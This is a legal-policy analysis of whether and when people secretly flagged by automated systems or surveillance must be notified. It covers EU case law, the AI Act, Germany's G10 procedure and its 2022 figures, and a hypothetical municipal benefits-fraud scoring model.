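Many organisations buy scores from others, so it can be unclear who makes the decision. A German bank refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a score. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the score and received only general information about how it worked. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU, and German data protection law has its own provision on scoring and credit reports.

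On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding on the contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation under Article 22, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

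In the SCHUFA ruling, one company produced the score and another acted on it, whereas the city does both. But in December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA test to a public employment service that used its own software to estimate jobseekers' prospects. The deciding factor was how far the counsellors' decisions depended on the estimate.

In the city, the score could influence whether to investigate and then whether to stop the payments. If investigators stopped payments in 1,900 of the 2,000 flagged cases, a court might conclude that they draw strongly on the score, although an accurate model and careful investigators could produce the same figure. If they stopped payments in 300 cases after visiting flats and reading bank statements, they would plainly be deciding for themselves, and Article 22 would not apply to their decisions to stop payments.

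By contrast, the model alone determines whom the city investigates, because the city investigates all 2,000 flagged claimants and, in this example, nobody else. Article 22 could cover that choice if being secretly investigated affects people as significantly as being refused a loan. The CJEU did not have to decide in SCHUFA whether it does.

Under Article 22, review by a competent person takes a decision outside the article and so removes the extra duty to inform. *La Quadrature* makes review compulsory and also requires the authority to write to the person affected. This approach makes more sense for a secret flag, because a reviewer who works from the same housing file as the model can be competent and conscientious and still not know that the flatmate has moved out.

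### SyRI: is a risk report significant?

The Hague District Court faced this question in its SyRI judgment of February 2020. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned that SyRI could harm the rights of poor people "without according them due process" (Milan, 2024).

SyRI worked in two stages. An agency first linked the files under pseudonyms and searched them by computer for matches with the risk model. It then restored the identities behind the matches, and analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the matches before the minister issued any risk reports. The Dutch state argued that no automated decision took place, because a report only suggested that someone was worth investigating.

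The court accepted that a risk report had no legal effect of its own, but found that it significantly affected its subject's private life. The court was reviewing the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so it did not need to decide whether SyRI met the exact definition in Article 22. The finding helps the city's claimants argue that a flag can matter before anyone loses money, but it is a modest precedent because it comes from a district court that left the Article 22 question open.

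The SyRI legislation required the minister to announce each project in the official gazette, but not to notify people individually. Eight months after the SyRI judgment, the CJEU held in *La Quadrature* that publication alone was not enough once an authority had identified someone for closer examination, and that the person had to be notified individually. In SyRI, that point came when the agency restored the identities behind the matches. Had the CJEU's rule applied, everyone whose file went to the analysts would have been due a letter once it would no longer jeopardise the authorities' work, including people who never became the subject of a risk report.

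### Police forces and the United Kingdom

If the city's investigators act as a criminal investigation authority, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on people or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least human intervention. As under the GDPR, the prohibition does not apply if an investigator really makes the decision.

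Article 13 of the directive is more useful to people under secret investigation. The police must make general information available to everyone. In specific cases, states must also legally require them to give the person further information where necessary, in particular if they collected the data without that person's knowledge. This is closer to notification after the fact than anything in Article 22, and it applies whether a machine or a human made the decision. But states may let the police delay, restrict or omit the information, for instance to protect an investigation.

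The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22 to permit solely automated decisions more widely, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and when judging this, organisations must consider how far profiling shaped the decision. They must give people information about significant automated decisions made about them, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result.

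The information duty in the British Act covers decisions an organisation has already made about the person, so it is closer to notification after the fact than a privacy statement is. The earlier British rule, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, was more exact. It required an organisation that made a significant automated decision under a legal power to notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then had a month to ask for a new decision. Neither version helps a claimant if an investigator made the decision about the payments, unless the flag itself counts as a significant decision.

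### The AI Act: a duty that starts in December 2027

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to assist in making them, must inform those people that they are subject to its use. The duty therefore applies even when a human signs off on the decision. For law enforcement, the Act refers to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive.

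Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The city might argue that its model does none of these things and only selects files for investigators to read. Claimants could reply that finding fraud is the first step towards revoking a benefit. They could add that, under the 2024 text of the Act, an Annex III system that profiles people is high-risk even if it only performs a preparatory task.

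Even if the claimants win that argument, the duty gives them little. The city would have to inform all 100,000, since all of them are subject to the use of the system, but a sentence on the application form might be enough. Article 26(11) does not require the city to tell the 2,000 that the model flagged them. Article 86 of the Act contains a separate right to an explanation.

The duty does not apply yet. Article 26 belongs to Chapter III, Section 3, which under the amended *Article 113* applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists the right to be informed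 under Article 26(11) among the provisions for which the negotiators agreed fixed dates in May 2026.

Several other parts of the Act do apply, but none of them obliges the city to tell claimants about a fraud score. Bans on certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose AI models followed in August 2025. Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must generally inform the people exposed to it. Two new bans, one on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

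Since February 2025, organisations had been obliged to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. The amendment reduces this to a duty to take measures that support such knowledge. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore too generous in maintaining that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate bill also called the Digital Omnibus. The bill would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited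 exceptions.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have resisted the redesign of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council compromise seemed to drop it. The governments revised the text again in May and agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They now have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament to the bill's data protection and online privacy rules in its *Ranking*.

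The current Article 22 remains in force until the two sides agree. The outcome matters more to banks and online retailers than to the city, which would rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Neither the current wording nor the Commission's would require the city to write to claimants whose files an investigator has closed.

### *Mekić v. X*: a duty triggered by the restriction

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain certain decisions whether a person or an automated system made them. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content or account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules must give that user a specific statement of reasons. The duty covers demotion, where a post stays online but fewer people see it. The Act's preamble expressly includes "shadow banning", which means limiting a user's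 visibility without their knowledge.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, discovered in October 2023 that his account no longer appeared in search suggestions on X, formerly Twitter. He had posted about an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material, and an automated system at X had linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. X did not notify him when it imposed the restriction, and he took the company to court.

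The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić in two judgments in July 2024. In one, it found that X had broken its contract with him and had failed to give the statement of reasons that Article 17 requires. In the other, it held under the GDPR that the restriction was a solely automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for his work. A hidden demotion can therefore fall under Article 22 even if the user can still post.

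Article 17 was the simpler route for Mekić because a restriction for an alleged breach of the rules was enough. He did not need to show that no human had taken part or that the effect on him was significant. The timing is also stricter than in *La Quadrature*. A platform must send the statement by the time the restriction starts, whereas an intelligence service may wait until notification is safe. Platforms have fewer investigations to protect, though the Act exempts some cases, such as deceptive mass advertising.

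A similar rule for benefits offices would cover a payment that the city secretly held back or a claim that it moved to the end of the queue. It would not cover the 450 claimants who were investigated but whose benefits the city never restricted. For them, the duty has to start with the closer examination, as in *La Quadrature*.

### Does notification need an individual?

The legal scholar Eleni Kosta challenges the idea of notification more fundamentally in *Algorithmic state surveillance*. The Strasbourg court's safeguards assume that the state watches an identifiable individual, who later learns about it and seeks a remedy. Kosta argues that algorithmic surveillance often works on groups and correlations instead. It can affect people because they resemble others in the data, even if nobody chose to watch them individually. It is then unclear whom the state should notify, and someone who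 did receive a notice might be unable to show how the surveillance had harmed them personally.

In *La Quadrature*, the CJEU decided whom to notify, at least for flags. The French search covered everybody and began without names, which is the situation Kosta describes. The court held that the duty to notify arises later, when the authority identifies someone. It also held, in paragraph 171, that everyone in the search was identifiable from the start, because the authorities could trace any match to a person. The city's model also works on correlations across 100,000 people, but it produces a list of 2,000 names with addresses.

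Kosta's objection is stronger when the authority never identifies individuals. Suppose the city uses its model only to choose districts and then sends inspectors to every street in them. Residents there receive more visits than people elsewhere, but the model has not singled out any of them, so paragraph 191 would require only general publication. SyRI came close to this. The authorities had used it only in what the state called problem districts, and The Hague District Court saw a risk that the system would discriminate against their residents.

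An authority that has analysed data without names would have to identify people before notifying them, which can also intrude on their privacy. Identification is often technically possible. Häuselmann cites a study in which fifteen demographic attributes were enough to re-identify 99.98% of the population of a US state. But Article 11 of the GDPR does not require organisations to collect extra information about people merely to comply with the regulation. For such an analysis, general publication is better than individual notification.

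Individual letters can also fail to reveal unequal treatment, even when every flagged person receives one. Suppose 20,000 of the city's claimants live in one district and receive 1,000 of the 2,000 flags, while the other 80,000 receive the rest. The model then flags 5% of claimants in that district and 1.25% elsewhere. A recipient can learn from a letter that the city has the wrong flatmate on file, but not that the rates differ between districts. The city could publish the number of flags for each district as part of the general information about its model, although the CJEU did not specify that this information must include such figures.

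## Postponing the notice: the German G10 procedure

If a law requires an authority to notify people, someone has to decide when each notice can go out. Under the German G10 Act, the intelligence services can postpone notice on their own for only a year. After that they need approval from an independent commission, which is one reason the European Court of Human Rights approved the system. Germany also publishes how many people the services decided to notify and how many they did not.

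The Act applies to three federal services: the domestic intelligence service (BfV), the foreign intelligence service (BND) and the military counter-intelligence service (MAD). The states' domestic intelligence services also use it, under their own commissions.

### From the end of the surveillance to the letter

Under Section 12 of the Act, the authority must notify an individual when surveillance of that person ends. The exceptions come in stages, which the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium (2024) sets out in its report on 2022, *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung des Brief-, Post- und Fernmeldegeheimnisses*. This panel of members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, oversees the intelligence services.

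An authority may postpone the notice as long as it cannot rule out a danger to the purpose of the surveillance, or as long as it can foresee wider harm to the interests of the country or one of its states. The first ground is easy to meet because the authority does not have to show that notice would probably do damage. The panel explains that, in practice, a service may want to resume the surveillance later or may still be watching the person by other means.

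The authority can postpone notice without the G10 Commission's consent for the first twelve months after the surveillance ends. After that, the Commission must approve any further postponement and decides how long it lasts. In Sweden, by contrast, the duty to notify lapsed after a year of secrecy.

The last stage is final non-notification, which requires the Commission to find unanimously that a ground for deferral still exists five years after the surveillance ended and will almost certainly continue to exist. A single dissenting member can therefore keep the case open. Deferral to protect the purpose of the surveillance requires only that a danger to that purpose cannot be ruled out, but final non-notification requires the members to be nearly certain that nobody will ever be able to rule it out.

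Suppose an intelligence service stops monitoring someone's communications on 30 June 2020. It can defer the notice until 30 June 2021 on its own. If it wants to wait longer, it needs the Commission's approval. The Commission might allow two more years, in which case the service would have to notify the person or ask again in June 2023. The Commission could not permanently excuse the service from giving notice before 30 June 2025.

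The decision to postpone notice is made for each person rather than for the operation as a whole. In a case published by the state parliament of Lower Saxony (Landtag Niedersachsen), the authorities notified some of the people affected but postponed notifying others because they could not rule out a danger to the purpose of the surveillance.

A benefits office could copy these stages, but it would need shorter periods. A year's delay is not long in a counter-espionage case, but if the city ran its model every month, the model could flag the same 500 claimants twelve times because of the old housing file before anyone notified them.

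### The Commission's two roles

The G10 Commission has five members and five deputies, and at least three in each group must be qualified to serve as judges. The Kontrollgremium appoints them for one parliamentary term after hearing the government. They are independent and take no instructions. They may read all the files, inspect the stored data and the software that processes it, and enter the services' offices at any time.

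The G10 Commission's main task is to approve or reject surveillance orders before they take effect, which it does at monthly meetings. In urgent cases, the intelligence service can start at once, but the chair or another member must confirm the order within three working days. Years later, the Commission may have to decide whether the target of an order it approved can be told about the surveillance. It also rules on complaints from people who suspect they are under surveillance.

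The G10 Commission may therefore have to judge its own earlier decisions, which was also an objection to Sweden's inspectorate. A letter allows its recipient to ask a court whether the surveillance was lawful, and the Commission has already said that it was. The German system handles this better than the Swedish one did, because courts take over once the letter arrives, but this does not help people who never receive a letter.

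### No court before the letter

Section 13 bars people under individual surveillance from challenging it in court until they receive notice, even if they strongly and correctly suspect a wiretap. Before notice, they can only complain to the G10 Commission, which investigates and informs them of the result.

The Commission received four such complaints in 2021 and nine in 2022. Three lawsuits over earlier surveillance were pending before the administrative courts in 2022, of which one was dismissed and two remained open. The panel gave the same account of lawsuits for 2021 without identifying the cases, so the two accounts may largely cover the same suits.

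In *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026), a reply to members of parliament from the party Die Linke, the German government argues that the Act postpones judicial review rather than abolishing it. In the meantime, it says, the Commission provides a substitute equal to court protection in substance and procedure.

The courts stay permanently closed to people whom the Commission decides never to notify, so "postponed" is accurate only for those who eventually get a letter. The claim that the Commission is an equal substitute for a court is also too generous, because the Commission hears only one side. Before deciding, it reads the original files and hears from the services, the ministries and the Chancellery. That may well be more information than a court would see, but the person under surveillance cannot point out, for example,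 that the phone belongs to somebody else.

### What the services decided in 2022

In 2022 the authorities examined whether they could notify 1,158 people and institutions whose surveillance had ended. The surveillance involved 195 operations, 186 of them run by the BfV. The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's report (2024) gives comparable figures for 2021.

| Decision | Individual surveillance, 2021 | Individual surveillance, 2022 | Strategic surveillance, 2022 | Data requests and IMSI catchers, 2022 |
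|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 100 (17%) | 187 (16%) | 4 | 88 (20%) |
| Defer | 317 (53%) | 761 (66%) | 10 | 305 (68%) |
| Never notify | 50 (8%) | 67 (6%) | 0 | 30 (7%) |
| Notice impossible | 134 (22%) | 143 (12%) | 2 | 25 (6%) |
| Total examined | 601 | 1,158 | 16 | 448 |

Notice is impossible when, for example, the subscriber turns out to be an invented person, the service never fully identified the target, or the target has died.

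More than half of the 1,158 targets were not suspects. German law distinguishes main targets, whom a service suspects of planning or committing certain serious offences, from secondary targets, who probably pass messages to or from a suspect or whose phone a suspect uses. In 2022 the authorities decided to notify 84 of 566 main targets and 103 of 592 secondary targets, so people who were not suspects were only slightly more likely to be notified.

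According to the panel, the services defer many letters to secondary targets because they assume the person is still in touch with the suspect or with others around the suspect. Some of the 331 secondary targets whose letters were deferred may have broken off contact years ago. They could correct the assumption, but nobody can ask them without revealing the surveillance. The claimants whose former flatmates still appear in the housing file are in the same position.

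Strategic surveillance is the German form of bulk interception. The BND searches international communications for terms connected with dangers such as terrorism, arms proliferation and people smuggling. The panel counted 2,726 search terms in 2022, and these picked out 543 communications. The BND does not have to notify people if it deletes their personal data immediately. This exception is reasonable, because immediate deletion leaves no file that could harm the person later. It also helps explain why only 16 people came up for a decision on notification. In 2021 the BND decided to notify two of 19 people.

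The last column covers lighter measures. The services may ask airlines, banks, postal companies and telecommunications providers for information about particular customers. They may also use an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a mobile phone mast to collect the SIM card numbers of nearby phones. Services often request data before or during a wiretap, so some of these 448 people are probably also among the 1,158. Nobody brought a complaint or lawsuit over these measures in 2022, although the authorities had decided to notify 88 people.

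### Why 16% is not the share who ever find out

The figures in the table count the decisions of one year, and two thirds of those decisions were deferrals, which come up again later. Someone whose letter the authorities deferred in 2021 may be among the 1,158 counted in 2022 and may receive a letter in 2024. The figures therefore do not show that five out of six people under surveillance in Germany never hear about it. Adding the two years together would also count some people twice.

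Excluding deferrals, the authorities reached a final outcome for 397 people in 2022. They decided to notify 187 of them, or 47%. Notice was impossible for 36%, and for the other 17% the Commission agreed that the person would never be told. In 2021 there were 284 final outcomes, and 35% of them were decisions to notify.

Even 47% is not the share of people who eventually find out, because easy cases close early, while difficult ones stay deferred and may end without notice. A reliable figure would require following everyone whose surveillance ended in a given year, such as 2015, until the last case closed, which neither annual report does.

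The yearly figures are even harder to interpret because the Commission must wait five years after surveillance ends before it can permanently rule out notification. For the 67 people it ruled out in 2022, surveillance had therefore ended in 2017 or earlier, while the 187 may include people whose surveillance ended only months before. The two numbers come from different periods, and the earlier one had far fewer targets.

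The difference between a yearly and an eventual share matters less for the city. If it copied section 12 and its first review matched the German one in 2022, about 80 of the 500 claimants with a wrong housing entry would receive a letter. The other 420 would have good reason to feel badly treated. But 80 letters would be enough to expose the fault in the housing file if they mentioned the second adult and a few recipients replied. Claimants who share a data error can benefit from one another's letters, whereas an uninformed wiretap target gains little from a letter to someone else.

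### One operation with thousands of targets

The three services had 386 main targets under individual surveillance in the first half of 2016 and 13,952 in the first half of 2022, 36 times as many. Over the same period, the number of operations rose only from 118 to 129.

The panel attributes the rise mainly to one BND operation against Islamist terrorism, which began in 2018 and continued into 2022. The figures rose to 716 in the second half of 2019, 4,468 a year later and 10,193 at the end of 2021, then fell to 8,322 in the second half of 2022. Secondary targets rose far more slowly, from 317 to 566 over the whole period. The 36-fold increase is therefore not evidence that German services expanded their wiretapping in general to the same extent.

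Legally, this operation is still individual surveillance. To add a person, a service must submit a separate application and obtain a separate order and the Commission's approval. Between the second half of 2021 and the first half of 2022, the number of main targets grew by 3,759, so the services must have added at least that many. That is roughly 630 people at each of six monthly meetings. If each meeting had lasted eight hours and covered nothing else, the members would have had about 46 seconds per person.

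The G10 Commission presumably did not consider each person separately, since staff can prepare the files and the Commission can discuss similar targets together. But the staff is small. According to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (2025), 33 people supported the panel in February 2025, and G10 matters belonged to one of their four units, which also examined the services' technical capabilities. With thousands of names, a review of each person can easily become a review of the criteria the service used to choose them. That may be the more useful check when software or a search pattern produces the names, but it will not catch someone listed by mistake.

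The same problem arises when notifications fall due, and in 2022 most of those decisions were still to come. The fall from 13,952 to 8,322 main targets means that at least 5,630 of those under surveillance in the first half of the year were no longer under surveillance in the second. Yet the authorities examined notification for only 566 main targets that year, and only six of the 195 operations concerned belonged to the BND. One likely reason is that the duty to notify begins when an operation ends, and this one was still running. When it ends, the authorities may face more than ten times as many decisions as in 2022, and each will require them to predict what would happen if a particular person knew about the surveillance.

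Outsiders also no longer get some of the information they would need to follow this. The panel's report on 2021 gave the number of operations in each field, such as espionage, Islamism and right-wing extremism. Its reports on 2022 and 2023 (the latter is Bundestag paper 21/3060) omit this breakdown, and the federal government refused on secrecy grounds to supply it when Die Linke asked.

A city that flags 2,000 people at a time has the same problem with numbers, but it is easier to solve because few of the cases need an individual prediction. The city could send the letter automatically when an investigator closes the file, and require the investigator to apply for an exception, with reasons, where a letter would do harm. An independent body would then need to read only the exceptions. The German procedure already works this way after twelve months, but two thirds of the cases fall under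 the exception, so it saves the Commission little work.

### Who has to prove that the surveillance was unlawful

People who do receive a notice can sue for damages, but a ruling of 13 February 2025 by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, makes such claims hard to win. The case concerned surveillance under the rules in force in 2017 and 2018. Claimants normally have to set out and prove the facts behind their claim. The court had to decide whether this burden shifts to the state when it has intruded on the privacy of telecommunications.

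The court held that the burden does not shift, at least where the G10 Commission has examined the measures and found them permissible, necessary and proportionate. The ruling continues a line of decisions from 2010, 2016 and 2018.

There is a good argument for requiring the claimant to prove the case. The G10 Commission, an independent body with full access to the files, has already checked the surveillance, so the case differs from one in which officials acted on their own authority and then asked a court to trust them. But secrecy disadvantages the claimant twice. The Commission approves the surveillance without hearing them, and they must later prove their case even though the evidence about whether the suspicion was justified is in the service's files.

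The words "at least" leave open the possibility of claims where the Commission never gave its approval. No independent body approves the city's flags in advance, so its benefits office could not rely on the court's main reason if a claimant sued over a secret investigation. The ruling concerns only damages, not the administrative courts' review of the surveillance itself.

### The Constitutional Court's deadline and the 2026 reform

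The Federal Constitutional Court has forced parliament to revise the Act. On 8 October 2024, it decided two complaints from 2016 about strategic surveillance. It accepted that international cyberattacks on essential infrastructure can be as grave a danger as an armed attack, but found the rules on searching international communications for such attacks partly unconstitutional. The law had to provide for removing purely domestic communications, protecting the most private matters, deleting data and independently overseeing legality.

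The complainants had waited eight years, and the BND had stopped this search in March 2019. The court left the rules in force until 31 December 2026, the deadline for a new law, as the police law professor Thiel (2026) notes.

The ruling also raised the question of who should oversee the services. The court described the G10 Commission as a body of its own kind, outside the judiciary, that substitutes for missing court protection. Germany also has the Independent Control Council (Unabhängiger Kontrollrat), which has reviewed the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad since January 2022. The Green politician Konstantin von Notz, who chaired the Kontrollgremium, called the arrangement "relatively complicated" in an interview with the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties organisation (*Wie steht es um die parlamentarische Kontrolle von Nachrichtendiensten*). He said the ruling made a close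 look at it necessary.

The government went far beyond the court's demands. The cabinet adopted a bill on 12 August 2026 that contains new laws for the BfV and the BND and, for the first time, a separate law for the Independent Control Council, according to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform*. Hausding's *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026) reports that Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told the Bundestag in September that the bill would strengthen oversight of the services and transfer it to the Council.

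The Bundestag passed an amended version of the bill on 13 November 2026, by 308 votes to 190 with 71 abstentions. All the votes in favour came from the governing CDU/CSU and SPD, according to the roll call in the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). Most Greens abstained, while the AfD and Die Linke voted against.

Few critics dispute that a reform was necessary. The press freedom organisation Reporter ohne Grenzen explicitly acknowledged the need in its comments on the draft. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argued in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026) that the government was giving the services unprecedented powers while weakening independent oversight and the rights of the people affected.

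A single council with enough staff could handle thousands of targets better than a commission that meets once a month. For the people under surveillance, the body's powers over notification matter more than which body holds them. Section 12 protects these people because an outside body must approve any delay longer than a year, and one dissenting member can block a decision never to notify them. If a transfer of oversight dropped either rule, it would weaken notification even if the new body were more professional.

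The reform also concerns people whom software singles out without any wiretap. *Verfassungswidrig und gefährlich* (2026), a netzpolitik.org article on the Humanistische Union's call to reject the bill, reports that the government planned to allow the BND and the BfV far more automated secret analysis of data across different authorities. The notification procedure described here starts with an intercepted communication, a request to a company or the use of an IMSI catcher. A computer search of data the authorities already hold is none of these, so a person it flags would be entitled to notification only under a separate rule.

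## Secrecy when the same model stays in use

Under the G10 Act, the period for giving notice begins when the surveillance ends. The city's fraud model has no comparable end point while it remains in use. An investigator may close a claimant's file in March, but the model scores all 100,000 claimants again in April. Until it stops using the model, the city could argue every year that any letter would help fraudsters work out how the model operates.

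That argument is partly right, but how much a letter would help fraudsters ranges from a good deal to hardly at all, and some reasons for silence last much longer than others.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

The simplest reason for secrecy is an open investigation. A claimant who hears that the city suspects an undeclared partner can clear out the partner's belongings before the inspector visits. The need for secrecy can also outlast the claimant's case. If the city has cleared a tenant but still suspects the landlord of selling false addresses, a letter to the tenant may warn the landlord. This reason no longer applies once the last connected investigation is over.

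Sources need protection for longer. If a neighbour reported the claimant, a letter that mentions something only the neighbour knew would identify the neighbour, and the two may live next door for another twenty years. Intelligence services also depend on foreign partners, who may stop supplying information if they fear it will be disclosed.

An authority may need to keep its methods secret for as long as it uses them. A fraud model stops working if fraudsters learn to avoid the patterns it looks for, and honest claimants would suffer too. Suppose 1% of the city's claimants commit fraud, and 300 of the 2,000 claimants the model flags are among them. To find 300 without the model, the city would have to investigate about 30,000 claimants chosen at random. Secrecy would then spare about 28,000 households an investigation, nearly all of them honest.

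Sometimes the law forbids disclosure. Under Article 73 of the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, banks and certain other businesses may not tell customers that they are checking, or have checked, their transactions for signs of crime. They also may not reveal that they have reported a customer to the financial intelligence unit, the national authority that receives such reports. There is good reason to keep the bank silent, because it does not know what the unit or the police are doing with the report and so cannot judge when it would be safe to tell the customer.

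It does not explain why the ban has no end. Article 73 sets no date after which the customer may be told, and it also covers checks that found nothing suspicious. The bank must keep a record of each check until five years after the customer leaves and then normally delete it, but the ban continues after that. Banks in an information-sharing partnership may tell one another about a suspicion if the financial intelligence unit agrees, so a mistaken suspicion can spread to several banks without the customer knowing. Article 76 lets customers obtain an explanation of automated decisions and challenge them, except in relation to a report of suspicion. The unit is better placed than the bank to know when a case is over, but Article 73 contains no procedure for it to lift the ban.

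The ban does not bind a benefits office, although a legislator could easily copy it.

### Secrecy about totals

Governments may also want to keep totals secret. In its answer of 30 June 2026 to Die Linke, the German federal government declined to answer seven of 16 questions about surveillance in 2022 and 2023. It withheld the breakdown of wiretaps by field and how often the intelligence services passed their findings to prosecutors or foreign authorities.

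The government reasoned that the distribution of wiretaps would show where the services put their staff and attention, and that people in a closely watched field might then change how they communicate. It also reasoned that figures on transfers abroad might destroy the trust of partner services. It refused to give members of parliament the figures even as classified information, because more people would then know them.

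Die Linke had argued that people whom the services watch usually expect it anyway. The government disagreed, and added that even if they did, the services' methods as a whole would still need protection. This second point is logically sound, because someone who correctly guesses that the state has tapped their phone still does not know how the service chose them or whom else it is listening to. But the argument has no time limit, and it will hold equally well in 2040 if the services still use the same methods.

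The government was replying to parliament, and section 12 of the G10 Act sets a separate test for letters to individuals. Even so, its case for hiding the totals is weak. The parliamentary oversight panel had already published the same breakdown of wiretaps for 2016 to 2021, and the government pointed to no resulting harm. In the same answer, the government disclosed that the Federal Criminal Police Office carried out 15 preventive wiretaps between May 2021 and April 2023 and 39 in the following two years, all in the field of religious ideology. The concern about foreign partners is more convincing, since a partner can stop cooperating whether or not its fears are reasonable.

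The city's equivalent would be the number of flags in each district. A fraudster could use those numbers to choose a false address where the model flags fewer people. But without them, nobody outside the city government could see whether the model flags people in one district disproportionately.

### A measure without an end

Wiretapping also stays in use after any one wiretap ends. The Strasbourg court accepted in *Klass* that a notice might reveal how an intelligence service works, so the problem is older than AI. However, learning about a past wiretap reveals little about the next one, because everybody knows that the state can tap phones and the service chooses each target separately. A letter about a flag gives one result of a calculation that the city applies to everyone, so people who collected enough letters could start to reconstruct the calculation.

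*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes a simulation of this process in which people adapt to a model they cannot see. They observe its decisions on known cases and update their beliefs about which of several possible models is in use. If the decisions are enough to tell the possible models apart, the hidden model's accuracy should gradually approach what it would be if these people knew the model exactly.

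This partly supports the city's case, because letters would let people observe more of its decisions. But fraudsters can already see decisions that the city cannot hide, such as stopped payments, so a model in long use would lose some secrecy even if the city sent no letters. The danger also comes mainly from people who can compare many results. A gang that files fifty false claims can vary the details and see which claims attract attention, whereas a family sees only its own letter.

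If a duty to notify begins when the measure ends, somebody has to define the end. The day an investigator closes the claimant's file is a better choice than the day the city replaces the model. Once the file is closed, the city no longer treats that claimant differently from the rest. If the end were the day the model is replaced, a city that adjusts its model slightly every year could say it has never replaced it.

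The wording of the exception matters just as much. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU let authorities delay notice for as long as it would jeopardise their tasks. A city that runs its model permanently could read this as permission to delay forever. That would be harder to justify under a rule that allowed delay only while notice would endanger the investigation of the individual claimant.

### What a letter would give away

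People who claim that disclosure would spoil the method are treating three separate pieces of information as one: that the city made a decision about a person, which data about that person it used, and how the model weighs those data. Suppose the model adds up the following points and flags everyone who reaches 60.

| Feature | Points | Can the claimant change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Second adult registered at the address | 40 | Yes, if the other person registers elsewhere |
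| Earlier overpayment on file | 25 | No |
| New address in the past year | 20 | Yes, by waiting before moving or reporting the move |
| Aged under 30 | 15 | No |
| Income reported late | 10 | Yes, by reporting it on time |

A letter could disclose only that the city flagged the claimant, investigated and closed the file. A fraudster whom the investigators missed would learn that they had been investigated and could be more careful. Fraudsters who received no letter could also infer that they were less likely to have been flagged. An average claimant has a 2% chance of being among the 2,000. If the city sent 1,700 letters and held back 300, the chance for a claimant without a letter would fall to 300 in 98,300, or about 0.3%. That would reassure a fraudster but wouldn't show them what to change, and the model may flag them next month.

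The city could also state in the letter which data it used, for example that its records show a second adult at the address. The 500 claimants with an outdated housing entry need this information. A fraudster with a hidden partner already knows who lives in the flat, and would learn only that the city has a record of it. The partner could then falsely register at another address, but that would leave a new trace. The city should normally have told all claimants in its privacy statement that it uses the housing file, so the letter would reveal little about its sources.

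Knowing the points helps a fraudster far more than an honest claimant. Suppose a claimant with a hidden partner and a new address has 60 points. A claimant who knows the table can see that reporting the move later is enough, since that lowers the score to 40 while the partner stays in the flat. An honest claimant with a wrong housing entry and an earlier overpayment has 65 points, which fall to 25 once the city corrects the entry, whether or not the claimant knows the points.

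Secrecy is therefore easiest to defend for the weights of features that people can easily fake. Nobody can undo an earlier overpayment, so an individual fraudster gains almost nothing from learning that it counts, although a gang might recruit people with clean records to make its claims. Late reporting is easy to change, but the only honest way to change it is to report income on time, which the city wants. Hiding the weight given to a claimant's age is even harder to justify, because a fraudster cannot change their age and secrecy may conceal discrimination.

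Withholding the weights does disadvantage honest people. A 25-year-old claimant with an earlier overpayment and a new address scores exactly 60 points, but would score only 45 without the points for age. Every entry in the file is correct, so a letter listing the data would not show this claimant that age made the difference. Someone else has to examine the weights on the claimant's behalf. If a company supplied the model, it may also invoke trade secrets, as in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case.

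### South Africa: no secrecy "in perpetuity"

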